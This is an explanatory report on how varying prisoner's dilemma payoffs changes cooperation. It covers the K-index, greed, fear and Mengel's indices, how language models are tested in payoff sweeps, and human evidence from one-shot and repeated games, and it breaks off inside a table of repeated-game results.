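# Finding where language models stop cooperating by varying the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma

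## The prisoner's dilemma, its four payoffs and the K-index

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but if both defect, each earns less than if both had cooperated. Social scientists have used the game since the 1950s to study why people help one another even when they would gain more by not helping. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models play it. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they work by taking in a text and writing a continuation.

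An experimenter can measure how firmly a player cooperates by changing the payoffs in steps, for example by raising the payoff for betraying a cooperator, and recording where cooperation stops. Such a series of games is a payoff sweep, and the stopping point is a cooperation threshold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in October 2025, traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and promises each one freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. Silence counts as cooperation and confession as defection.

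### The four payoffs

If the game treats both players alike, four numbers define it. In the most familiar version they are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Payoff to you | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect.

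The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The dilemma arises because R > P, so two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

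This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. A player who cares only about their own payoff defects whether T is 3.01 or 300, so that player has no cooperation threshold in a single round. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people nevertheless cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, so the sizes of the payoffs may matter. A player who cooperates at T = 4 and defects at T = 5 is either weighing something besides their own earnings or not reasoning by dominance.

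Many experimenters add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah introduced in 1965. It ensures that mutual cooperation produces the largest joint total. In the familiar game, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. At T = 7 the condition fails, and two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Even in a single round, each player can expect about 3.08 if each cooperates with probability 5/6. Some defections at T = 7 may therefore come from a player who wants both sides to do well, and the choices alone do not distinguish that player from a selfish one.

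The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows 2R to equal T + S, while Gächter and colleagues require 2R to be larger. Earlier experimenters often ignored this condition. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed a dataset of human experiments in which 66 games had their payoffs in the right order, and 30 of those failed the condition on 2R.

### Repetition

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. In theory, whether they should cooperate then depends largely on whether they know when the game will end. If both know that it lasts exactly ten rounds, both should defect in the tenth, because it is an ordinary single game. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they should defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the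 first. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and to stay certain even after watching the other cooperate round after round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slight doubt about the other's rationality can be enough to make cooperation sensible.

Backward induction doesn't work without a known last round. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that the game goes on after each round. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's experiment, described a strategy now called GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Against a GRIM player, steady cooperation in the familiar game earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperation therefore earns more when δ is above 1/2. That threshold depends on the payoffs, so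 they now matter even to a player who looks only at their own earnings.

### How a language model plays

A language model plays the game by reading a prompt that explains the rules and replying with the name of an option. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play this way. Each prompt contained the rules, a history of the earlier rounds and a request for a choice, in that order. The rules included the number of rounds and the payoffs, which were written in plain sentences (if both choose J, each gets 3 points, and so on).

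Affonso took this layout from Akata and colleagues, whose *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) used J for cooperation and F for defection. Neutral letters keep the morally loaded words "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompt. Affonso also drew one of six letter pairs at random for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in each round, in case a model is biased toward a particular letter or the first option. Other researchers use different labels and much larger payoffs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) labels the options A0 and A1 and sets T, R and P to 300, 200 and 100 points.

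The same prompt can produce different replies because a model picks its words partly by chance. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice; Affonso set it to 1.0, which keeps the replies variable. Experimenters therefore repeat the prompt and report a cooperation rate, the share of all choices that were cooperative. The number of repetitions limits how small a change in this rate a sweep can detect. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 independent replies and about 5 points with 400. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a design with 30 simulations per condition, each ten rounds long. Those 300 rounds provide less information than 300 independent replies would, since each choice can depend on the rounds before it.

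Some replies contain no recognisable choice. Affonso excluded these, which made up less than 1% of the total. The design in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* allows one retry and then records a defection. If one choice in ten is still unreadable after the retry, a model that otherwise always cooperates is recorded as cooperating 90% of the time. The rule could distort a payoff sweep more, because if unreadable replies became more common at some payoffs, the extra defections would look like a response to incentives.

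A model may also misunderstand the game. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) checked for this by testing whether its three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all since superseded) understood the rules and could read a record of past play. The length of the game needs as much care as the payoffs. Affonso's prompts announced ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round, whatever the value of T.

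### K, greed and fear

A sweep over T and a sweep over S run along different scales. To compare games with different payoffs, researchers condense the four numbers into an index. Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, discussed the best known one, the K-index:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

The numerator is what the players gain by both cooperating instead of both defecting. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher K means weaker incentives to defect. The familiar game has K = 2/5 = 0.4. Grinberg and Hristova credit the index to Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 work. They give it a range of 0.1 to 0.9 and note that people cooperate more often when it is higher.

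Two further measures cover the incentives to defect, on the same scale:

greed = (T − R) / (T − S)

fear = (P − S) / (T − S)

Greed is the gain from betraying a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector. If the four payoffs are points on a line, P and R divide the distance from S to T into three parts: fear from S to P, K from P to R, and greed from R to T. As fractions of that distance, the parts add up to 1, so K = 1 − greed − fear. In the familiar game, greed is 0.4 and fear is 0.2, so K is 0.4. The second condition, 2R > T + S, holds exactly when greed is below one half.

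K equals 1 minus the sum of greed and fear, so games with different levels of greed and fear can have the same K. For example, raising R to 4 and P to 2 in the familiar game gives payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. K is still 0.4, but greed falls to 0.2 and fear rises to 0.4. A player who mainly fears the sucker's payoff should cooperate less in the new game, while one who is mainly drawn by the temptation payoff should cooperate more. Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which people cooperated at different rates in games with equal K.

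Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, kept the two incentives apart in a different way. An earlier version, Mengel (2015), in *Risk and Temptation*, describes risk as the percentage loss from cooperating alone against a defector, and temptation as the percentage gain from defecting alone against a cooperator. With a third index for efficiency, the formulas are:

TEMPT = (T − R) / T

RISK = (P − S) / P

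EFF = (R − P) / R

Mengel's TEMPT, RISK and EFF have the same numerators as greed, fear and K but different denominators. Raising T alone changes TEMPT but not RISK or EFF, whereas it changes K, greed and fear all at once. Mengel's indices therefore suit an experimenter who wants to vary one incentive at a time. However, adding the same amount to every payoff changes Mengel's indices but not K, greed or fear. If S is 0, as in many games that researchers have given to models, RISK also equals 1 whatever the value of P.

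There are many more such indices. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, found that several of them are the same formula written differently and that the rest fall into six families, which they link to prosociality, greed, fear and risk. None of the indices they tested explained more than 7.57% of the variation in human cooperation, so a value of K does not reliably predict what players will do.

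### How far a sweep can go

The table shows two sweeps that start from the same kind of game. In both, R stays at 3 and P at 1, so EFF is always 0.67.

| T | S | K | Greed | Fear | TEMPT | RISK | 2R > T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | no |
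| 5 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | −5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6 | yes |

A temptation sweep can at most halve K, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while T is between R and 2R − S, and the denominator of K doubles over that range. Here T can range from 3 to 6, which lowers K only from 0.67 to 0.33. At T = 3, betraying a cooperator no longer earns anything extra, and at T = 6 the second condition fails. An experimenter who wants lower values has to start from a lower K, for instance by raising P.

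Lowering S has no such limit, since a smaller S makes 2R > T + S easier to satisfy. With T = 5 and S = −5, K falls to 0.2. This sweep lowers K by raising fear, while greed falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so a player who stops cooperating here is probably not giving in to temptation. Once S is negative, the lone cooperator also loses points instead of gaining none. Adding 5 to every payoff removes the minus sign and turns the last game in the table into 10, 8, 6 and 0. K, greed and fear stay the same, while RISK drops from 6 to 1 and EFF from 0.67 to 0.25.

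Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes none of the six measures, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that this change alone shifted cooperation substantially in five commercial models, often in opposite directions. It is therefore safest to keep the payoffs at a similar scale throughout a sweep.

Affonso's experiment includes four prisoner's dilemmas, all with R = 3 and S = 0. The canonical game has T = 5 and P = 1. The "medium" game raises T to 6, and the "harsh" game raises it to 7. The "mild" game lowers T to 4 but raises P to 2. Its label is misleading because, although its greed is only 0.25, its fear is 0.5 and its K of 0.25 is the lowest of the four, below even the harsh game's 0.29. The medium and harsh games fail the strict second condition. Affonso's overall cooperation rates, which in April 2026 ranged from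 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, pool these four games with six others, such as contributions to a public good. The rates can therefore be used to rank the models, but not to locate a threshold for any of them.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

A player's threshold is a switching point, the value of a payoff such as T at which the player switches from cooperating to defecting while everything else stays fixed. Some players have no switching point. Gächter and colleagues gave each participant eight games with different payoffs, and among the students 67% switched at least once, 25% always defected and 8% always cooperated. Players who switch may not have a single switching point either. For 31% of the students, there was at least one pair of games, differing only in temptation, in which the student cooperated when the temptation was higher and defected when it was lower.

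A group's threshold is usually the payoff at which its cooperation rate crosses 50%. If every member switches exactly once, this is the median of their switching points. For example, if five people switch at T = 3.5, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6, the group's threshold is 5, and its cooperation rate declines gradually even though each person switches abruptly. Repeated replies from one language model can also produce a gradual curve, but there the slope means that the model's answers to the same question vary.

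A curve can also miss the 50% line or cross it more than once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a sweep over the similarity between a model and its partner, with the payoffs fixed. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to 0% at higher similarity. A single number would not describe either model properly, and the same could be true in a payoff sweep.

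The theoretical threshold is the payoff at which a player who wants only to maximise their own total would stop cooperating. It depends on assumptions about the partner and the length of the game. A single round has no such threshold, and neither does a game with a known last round. Against a GRIM partner with δ = 1/2, the threshold is T = 5. A model that switches to defection there acts as a pure maximiser would. If it keeps cooperating until T = 5.8, it gives up points that a pure maximiser would take.

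A cooperation rate from one set of payoffs cannot show any of this. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen model cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and with changing ones. Its rate would be 100% whether it would defect for one more point or would not defect for any number of points. A rate near 50% is just as ambiguous. In the similarity experiment, GPT-4o mixed its two choices at every level, but a model with a sharp switching point can also score 50% if it is tested at that point. A sweep of the payoffs distinguishes these cases and gives a result in points, which experimenters can compare with human thresholds and theoretical predictions.

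## How payoffs change human cooperation in one-shot games

Judging whether a language model stops cooperating early or late requires a human threshold for comparison. Anonymous one-shot games give the simplest one. Nobody can retaliate or build a reputation, so a change in the payoffs can affect people only through what they want or what they expect the other player to do. Gächter and colleagues measured these effects in three experiments with 1,993 participants, published in the *European Economic Review* in July 2024.

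### Fifteen games with widely varied payoffs

In the preliminary experiment, 62 students at the University of Nottingham sat in a laboratory and played 17 games, 15 of which meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The students did not learn their partners' choices until they had finished every game. The experimenters then drew one game at random for each pair and paid both players what they had earned in it, up to £12. Cooperation rates in the 15 prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 37% to 77%.

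Some of these games form short payoff sweeps, with three steps each. The payoffs are in pounds:

| Payoff that changes | Fixed payoffs | Cooperation rate at each step |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0.2, 4.8, 8 | T = 12, R = 10.8, S = 0 | 77%, 55%, 44% |
| P = 0.2, 4.8, 8 | T = 12, R = 8.4, S = 0 | 66%, 60%, 37% |
| S = 4.6, 2.4, 0 | T = 12, R = 10.8, P = 4.8 | 65%, 68%, 55% |
| S = 4.6, 2.4, 0 | T = 12, R = 8.4, P = 4.8 | 53%, 56%, 60% |

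Cooperation fell in both sweeps over P. In each case, a straight line between the last two steps crosses 50% a little above P = £6. This group threshold is rough because the margin of error with 62 people is about ±12 percentage points. Lowering the sucker payoff, S, had no consistent effect, and in the last row cooperation rose as S fell to zero.

Across all 15 games, cooperation closely followed EFF, Mengel's index of the gain from mutual cooperation. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the games had the same order on both. Cooperation was about 4 points higher for each 0.1 increase in EFF. The rank correlation of cooperation with TEMPT was −0.27, and with RISK it was zero.

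In the sweeps over P, people may have cooperated less because they had more to lose, rather than because mutual cooperation gained them less. Since S was 0, raising P from £0.20 to £8 raised the loss from cooperating with a defector by the same amount, while RISK stayed at 1.

The sweeps over S are evidence against that reading. If the loss alone mattered, lowering S from £4.60 to £0 should have had about the same effect as raising P from £0.20 to £4.80, because each change raises the loss by £4.60. But lowering S changed cooperation by −10 points in one sweep and +7 in the other, while raising P changed it by −22 and −6.

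The experiment gives little information about temptation. Only one pair of games differed in TEMPT alone, and for that pair the experimenters changed R and kept T at £12. Across the 15 games, TEMPT had no statistically significant effect. Its effect became significant when Gächter and colleagues added the two games that fail the conditions, so the result depends on the choice of games.

### Eight games that separate the incentives

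For their main experiments, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that vary each of Mengel's indices independently of the other two. R is always 500 tokens. T is 600 or 800, which sets TEMPT to 0.17 or 0.38. P is 200 or 400, which sets EFF to 0.60 or 0.20. S is 45% or 10% of P, which sets RISK to 0.55 or 0.90.

In Study 1, 162 students from Nottingham and 160 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each played all eight games online. They again received no feedback between games, and the experimenters paid them for one game drawn at random. In Study 2, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played one game each.

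The options had the neutral names A and B, and participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they could choose. They also estimated how likely the other player was to choose A. The last three columns show the cooperation rates:

| Game | T | P | S | K | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.59 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
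| G2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.52 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| G3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.42 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| G4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| G5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.24 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| G6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.18 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| G7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.16 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| G8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.13 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Each index changes in four pairs of games. Averaging the differences in cooperation over those pairs gives the following changes, in percentage points:

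| Change in the game | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 600 to 800 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| P falls from 400 to 200, and S in proportion | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| S falls from 45% to 10% of P | −2 | −3 | −1 |

### Temptation matters when people see several games

People who played all eight games cooperated less when T was higher. Among the students, the rate fell from 49% in G1 to 36% in G3, and it also fell in the other three pairs of games that differ only in T. The largest drop was among the workers, from 60% in G2 to 40% in G4.

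When each person saw only one game, the effect disappeared. Cooperation was lower at T = 800 in two pairs and higher in the other two. Study 2 was large enough to detect an effect like the one in Study 1. In a regression that adjusts for age, income and other characteristics, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 4. The 11-point fall among the workers in Study 1 lies well outside that range.

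Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation affects people more when it stands out. Someone who has just seen T = 600 notices that 800 is more, while someone who sees only 800 has nothing to compare it with. They add that participants may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to react to the changing numbers. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

The two studies also paid participants differently. The extra 200 tokens for betrayal were worth $2 in Study 1 and 80 cents in Study 2, but participants in Study 1 had only a one-in-eight chance of being paid for any given game. Many people in Study 2 also seem to have favoured option A whatever the payoffs. Cooperation was 31 points lower when the cooperative option was B, a much larger effect than that of any payoff.

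This habit would make a real effect look smaller. If 31% of participants chose A regardless and the rest responded to T as strongly as the workers in Study 1, the 11-point fall would shrink to about 7 or 8 points, which is still outside the range consistent with Study 2. So inattention alone probably doesn't explain why the effect disappeared.

An earlier version of the paper, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), reports that temptation had the largest effect on cooperation. The 2024 paper reports the same for Study 1, but describes the effect of the gain from mutual cooperation as its most robust result because it appeared in all three experiments. The experiment's design therefore matters when comparing people with language models. A model that receives each game in a new conversation cannot compare different values of T, so it is most similar to the people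 in Study 2. If it plays the whole series in one conversation, it is closer to the students.

### The gain from mutual cooperation matters in both designs

Lowering P from 400 to 200 triples the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, from 100 tokens to 300. In the regressions, the higher EFF significantly increased cooperation among the students, the workers who played eight games and the workers who played one.

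In Study 2, however, a larger gain from cooperating raised cooperation by 14 points in both pairs of games when T was 600, but by only 3 points and zero when T was 800. The workers in Study 1 showed a similar pattern, with increases of 9 and 12 points at the lower T and almost none at the higher one. Only the students responded about equally at both levels. A larger gain may therefore do little to increase cooperation in some groups when the temptation is high.

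The comparison between EFF and TEMPT also depends on the units. In Study 1, an increase of 0.1 in TEMPT lowered cooperation by 4 to 5 points, while an increase of 0.1 in EFF raised it by 1.5 to 2.5. But EFF varied by 0.4 across the games and TEMPT by 0.21, so the students' cooperation changed by about the same amount over the range of each.

Gächter and colleagues list several motives that could make people respond to R − P. Some people dislike unequal outcomes, so they favour the two outcomes where both players earn the same, and mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. Others want to maximise the joint total, think of the other player as a teammate, or believe that cooperating is simply right. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these motives, and Gächter and colleagues call their explanations speculative.

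Players' expectations about each other also affect cooperation. Students who were certain that the other player would cooperate were 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate than students who were certain that the other player would defect. Students also expected less cooperation when T was higher. By the paper's estimate, changes in expectations account for 21% of the effect of T on students' cooperation and 37% of the effect of EFF. These estimates assume that nothing else influences both beliefs and choices, which could be wrong if, for example, people who have decided to defect then assume that others will do the same.

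Sequential games avoid this difficulty because the second player sees the first player's choice before responding and doesn't have to guess it. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, gave people eight such games with different payoffs. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when they had less to gain by defecting. Temptation can therefore affect people directly, even when they know that the other player has cooperated. Each person again saw several games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would hold if they saw only one.

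### Why the sucker payoff had so little effect

Lowering S had no significant effect on cooperation in any of the three experiments by Gächter and colleagues. Their explanation is that S matters only to people who think the other player is likely to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway.

The sequential games suggest another possible explanation for the flat response to S. Baader and colleagues found that second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would reduce the first mover's payoff more. That reduction is R − S, so it grows as S falls. In a simultaneous game, lowering S would then make cooperation riskier for the player, but it would also make defection more harmful to a partner who cooperates. For someone who cares about the partner, these effects could roughly cancel out. The flat response is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind being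 exploited.

### K predicts the trend but not the threshold

Gächter and colleagues also tested whether K predicts cooperation. Among the students, ranking the eight games by K nearly matched their order by cooperation rate, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Among the workers, the correlation was about 0.6 in both studies, which is not significant with only eight games. When they analysed individual choices instead of the eight averages, higher K significantly increased cooperation in all three groups.

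The effect is modest. Across the 24 cooperation rates in the table, an increase of 0.1 in K goes with about 3 points more cooperation, so going from K = 0.13 in G8 to 0.59 in G1 should add about 14 points (95% range roughly 4 to 25). According to Gächter and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2022) found a somewhat steeper slope of 4.4 points for each 0.1.

Two games with different values of K can also produce the same cooperation rate. The students cooperated 38% of the time in both G4, where K is 0.38, and G5, where it is 0.24. Greed is higher in G4 (0.38 against 0.24), and fear is higher in G5 (0.52 against 0.23). K gives greed and fear equal weight, so it predicts more cooperation in G4. A stronger response to greed than to fear would explain why the students cooperated equally in the two games. The workers who played all eight games cooperated more in G5 (50%) than in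 G4 (40%), the opposite of what K predicts.

The table gives no single value of K at which a group's cooperation rate drops below 50%. The students were below 50% in every game, so their threshold, if they have one, lies above K = 0.59. The workers who played eight games fell below 50% between K = 0.52 and K = 0.42, but were back at 50% when K was 0.24. Those who played one game were above 50% down to K = 0.38, fell to 47% at 0.24, and were above 50% again at 0.16 and 0.13. Small samples may explain some of these reversals, but anyone claiming that humans stop cooperating at a certain K would still need to specify which people, which payoffs and how many games each person played.

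### Individual thresholds

These rates change gradually, but individuals differ widely. Of the workers who played eight games, 70% switched between cooperating and defecting at least once, 17% always defected and 13% always cooperated. Among the students, 67% switched, 25% always defected and 8% always cooperated. People who never switch limit how far a group's rate can move, so the students' cooperation rate had to stay between 8% and 75%. It ranged from 28% to 49%.

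These shares also depend on how widely the payoffs vary. In the 15-game experiment, which covered a much wider range, 81% of the students switched, 8% always defected and 11% always cooperated. Some of the people who always defected in the eight games would probably have cooperated if the payoff for mutual cooperation had been high enough. A player who never switches may have a threshold outside the range of payoffs tested.

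Those who did switch were often inconsistent. Gächter and colleagues compared 12 pairs of games that differ in only one index and counted how often someone cooperated in the less favourable game but defected in the more favourable one. 24% of the students never did this, and 59% did it more than once. The figures for the workers were 16% and 64%. Few people did it more than once for the same index, so their choices were noisy but not random. For most people, a threshold is better described as a range of payoffs over which cooperation becomes less likely.

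Changing expectations may account for some of the switching. The 32 people in Study 1 who cooperated in exactly four of the eight games put the other player's chance of cooperating at 61% on average in the games where they cooperated and 46% in those where they defected. But some people who always cooperated expected fairly little cooperation from others. Gächter and colleagues think altruism or moral principle explains these people's behaviour better than reciprocity does.

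### Mengel's meta-analysis points to risk

Mengel reached a different conclusion in 2018. Her meta-analysis of 96 studies, with more than 3,500 participants, indicates that risk best explains why cooperation differs between one-shot games. In the 73 games that people played once or against changing partners, cooperation was 2.6 points lower for each 0.1 increase in RISK. TEMPT had no effect once she controlled for RISK and EFF. In the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that policies which make cooperation less risky are likely to work better than attempts to reduce temptation.

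Gächter and colleagues repeated her analysis using only the 36 games that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The estimated effect of RISK fell from 2.6 points to 0.5 and was no longer significant. Most of the association came from games that fail the second condition, 2R > T + S. In those games, a higher S makes it even better for the pair when only one player cooperates, so people who want a large joint total have an extra reason to cooperate.

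With only 36 games, however, the new estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2 for each 0.1 increase in RISK, which includes Mengel's original figure. The re-analysis weakens the evidence that risk matters but doesn't show that it has no effect. In the same games, cooperation falls by an estimated 4.9 points for each 0.1 increase in TEMPT, close to the 4 to 5 points in Study 1, but this estimate is also too uncertain to be significant. The studies differ in instructions and procedures as well as payoffs, so the effect of any one payoff is harder to isolate than in a controlled sweep.

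### Other controlled sweeps

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating temptation from risk. They kept R and P fixed and combined high and low values of T and S to make four games. Gächter and colleagues report that greed affected cooperation more than fear did in these games. Participants met a new partner in each game but learned the result before the next one, so earlier outcomes could influence later choices. Ahn and colleagues also found that people who had coordinated successfully in a different game beforehand cooperated more.

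Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016), in *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, ran a longer sweep, varying P over 11 one-shot games while holding the other payoffs fixed. Everyone played all 11 games without feedback. Gächter and colleagues report that cooperation fell as P rose, which agrees with the sweeps over P in the 15-game experiment. Because raising P both reduces the gain from mutual cooperation and increases the loss from cooperating alone, we can't tell from this result which change people were responding to.

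Vlaev and Chater (2006) varied K directly. According to the summary by Gächter and colleagues, cooperation increased with K, but participants again saw the result of each game before playing the next. Charness and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by giving different groups different values of R. Cooperation rose with R, so payoffs can affect people who have no other game for comparison. But raising R makes mutual cooperation more rewarding and also makes betrayal less tempting, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

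*The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* reports that people cooperated more when the payoffs were gains than when they were losses, and that the size of this difference depended on how risky the game was. If cooperation falls as a sweep lowers S from 0 to −5, some of the fall may therefore come from the prospect of losing money.

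## How payoffs change human cooperation in repeated games

In a repeated game, the payoffs also determine how much a defector stands to lose in later rounds. In the experiments behind Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 book, pairs of students played the same game 300 times in a row, with different payoffs for different groups of pairs. Cooperation generally rose with R and fell with T, as the K-index does.

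Later experimenters ruled out backward induction by letting chance end the game. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random endings to the laboratory in 1978, according to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023). In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó ran the first experiment in which people played several such games in one session. Because the experimenter sets the probability δ that the game continues after each round, theory gives exact thresholds to compare with what people do.

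### When punishment can sustain cooperation

Suppose that both players use GRIM, which punishes a single defection permanently. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so two cooperators each expect a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects from the start gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives the first threshold:

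δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Above this value, two GRIM players are in equilibrium: neither can earn more by switching to another strategy. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, so self-interested players above the threshold could cooperate but won't necessarily do so.

The formula does not include the sucker payoff, S, because it assumes that the partner is certain to start by cooperating, so no one who cooperates ever gets S. Lowering S from 0 to −1,000 would not change the threshold, although few people would then risk cooperating with a stranger. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, call this insensitivity to S an obvious deficiency of the criterion, which many economists still use.

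### Risk dominance and the K-index

A second threshold allows for doubt about the partner. Suppose that the partner either plays GRIM or always defects, and that you choose between the same two strategies. Your expected totals are:

| | Partner plays GRIM | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You play GRIM | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| You always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Cooperation is risk dominant if GRIM does at least as well as constant defection when the partner is equally likely to play either. In that case the top row must add up to at least as much as the bottom row. The term δP/(1 − δ) appears in both rows and cancels, which leaves

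R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ)

Moving S to the right and P to the left gives (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S. Dividing by T − S and multiplying by 1 − δ then gives

(R − P)/(T − S) ≥ 1 − δ

The left side is K, so the condition is

δ ≥ 1 − K = (T + P − R − S) / (T − S)

Replacing GRIM with tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, gives the same result. Both strategies lose the first round to a partner who always defects and then defect themselves, and both cooperate throughout when they play each other.

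Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2011) derived this threshold from axioms about how players choose between equilibria. Blonski and Spagnolo reached the same formula using John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of risk dominance. An index from the 1960s that described experimental data therefore contains the same combination of payoffs as a later theory of which equilibrium players will select.

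The identity implies that cooperation is risk dominant in a repeated game when K is at least 1 − δ, the chance that the game stops after any round. For example, K = 0.4 is high enough if that chance is 0.3, but not if it is 0.5. In a single round δ is 0, so K would have to be at least 1, which is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma. This justification for K therefore does not apply to one-shot games, which may be one reason K predicted cooperation there only loosely.

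The identity also explains why K gives greed and fear equal weight. Greed matters if the partner cooperates, and fear matters if the partner defects, so a player who thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely weighs greed and fear equally. A player who expects cooperation should respond more to greed.

In the familiar game, the two thresholds give different predictions as the temptation payoff T rises. At δ = 1/2, GRIM can sustain cooperation until T reaches 5, but cooperation is risk dominant only until T reaches 4. If S falls by one point, the risk-dominance limit also falls by one point, to T = 3, while the GRIM limit stays at 5.

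### Human cooperation at three rewards and four continuation probabilities

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the 2023 paper, compiles human cooperation rates for twelve repeated games. All have T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while R is 32, 40 or 48. Dal Bó and Fréchette used these payoffs in 2011 with δ = 0.5 and 0.75. Eight of the twelve rates come from earlier experiments, many of them by Dal Bó and Fréchette.

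For the other four, Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam between December 2022 and May 2023. Participants played up to 15 games, each with a randomly drawn partner. The options had the neutral names A and B, and participants read in the instructions that a δ of 0.95 was like rolling a twenty-sided die after each round and stopping on a 20. The experimenters paid each person for one game drawn at random.

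The thresholds follow from the formulas. With R = 32, for example, the first is 18/25 = 0.72. K is 7/38 = 0.18, so the second is 0.82. The last four columns show the cooperation rates over all rounds and games:

| R | K | GRIM can sustain cooperation from δ = | Cooperation is risk dominant from δ = | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 8% | 19% | 36% | 52% |
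| 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 21% | 60% | 80% | 83% |
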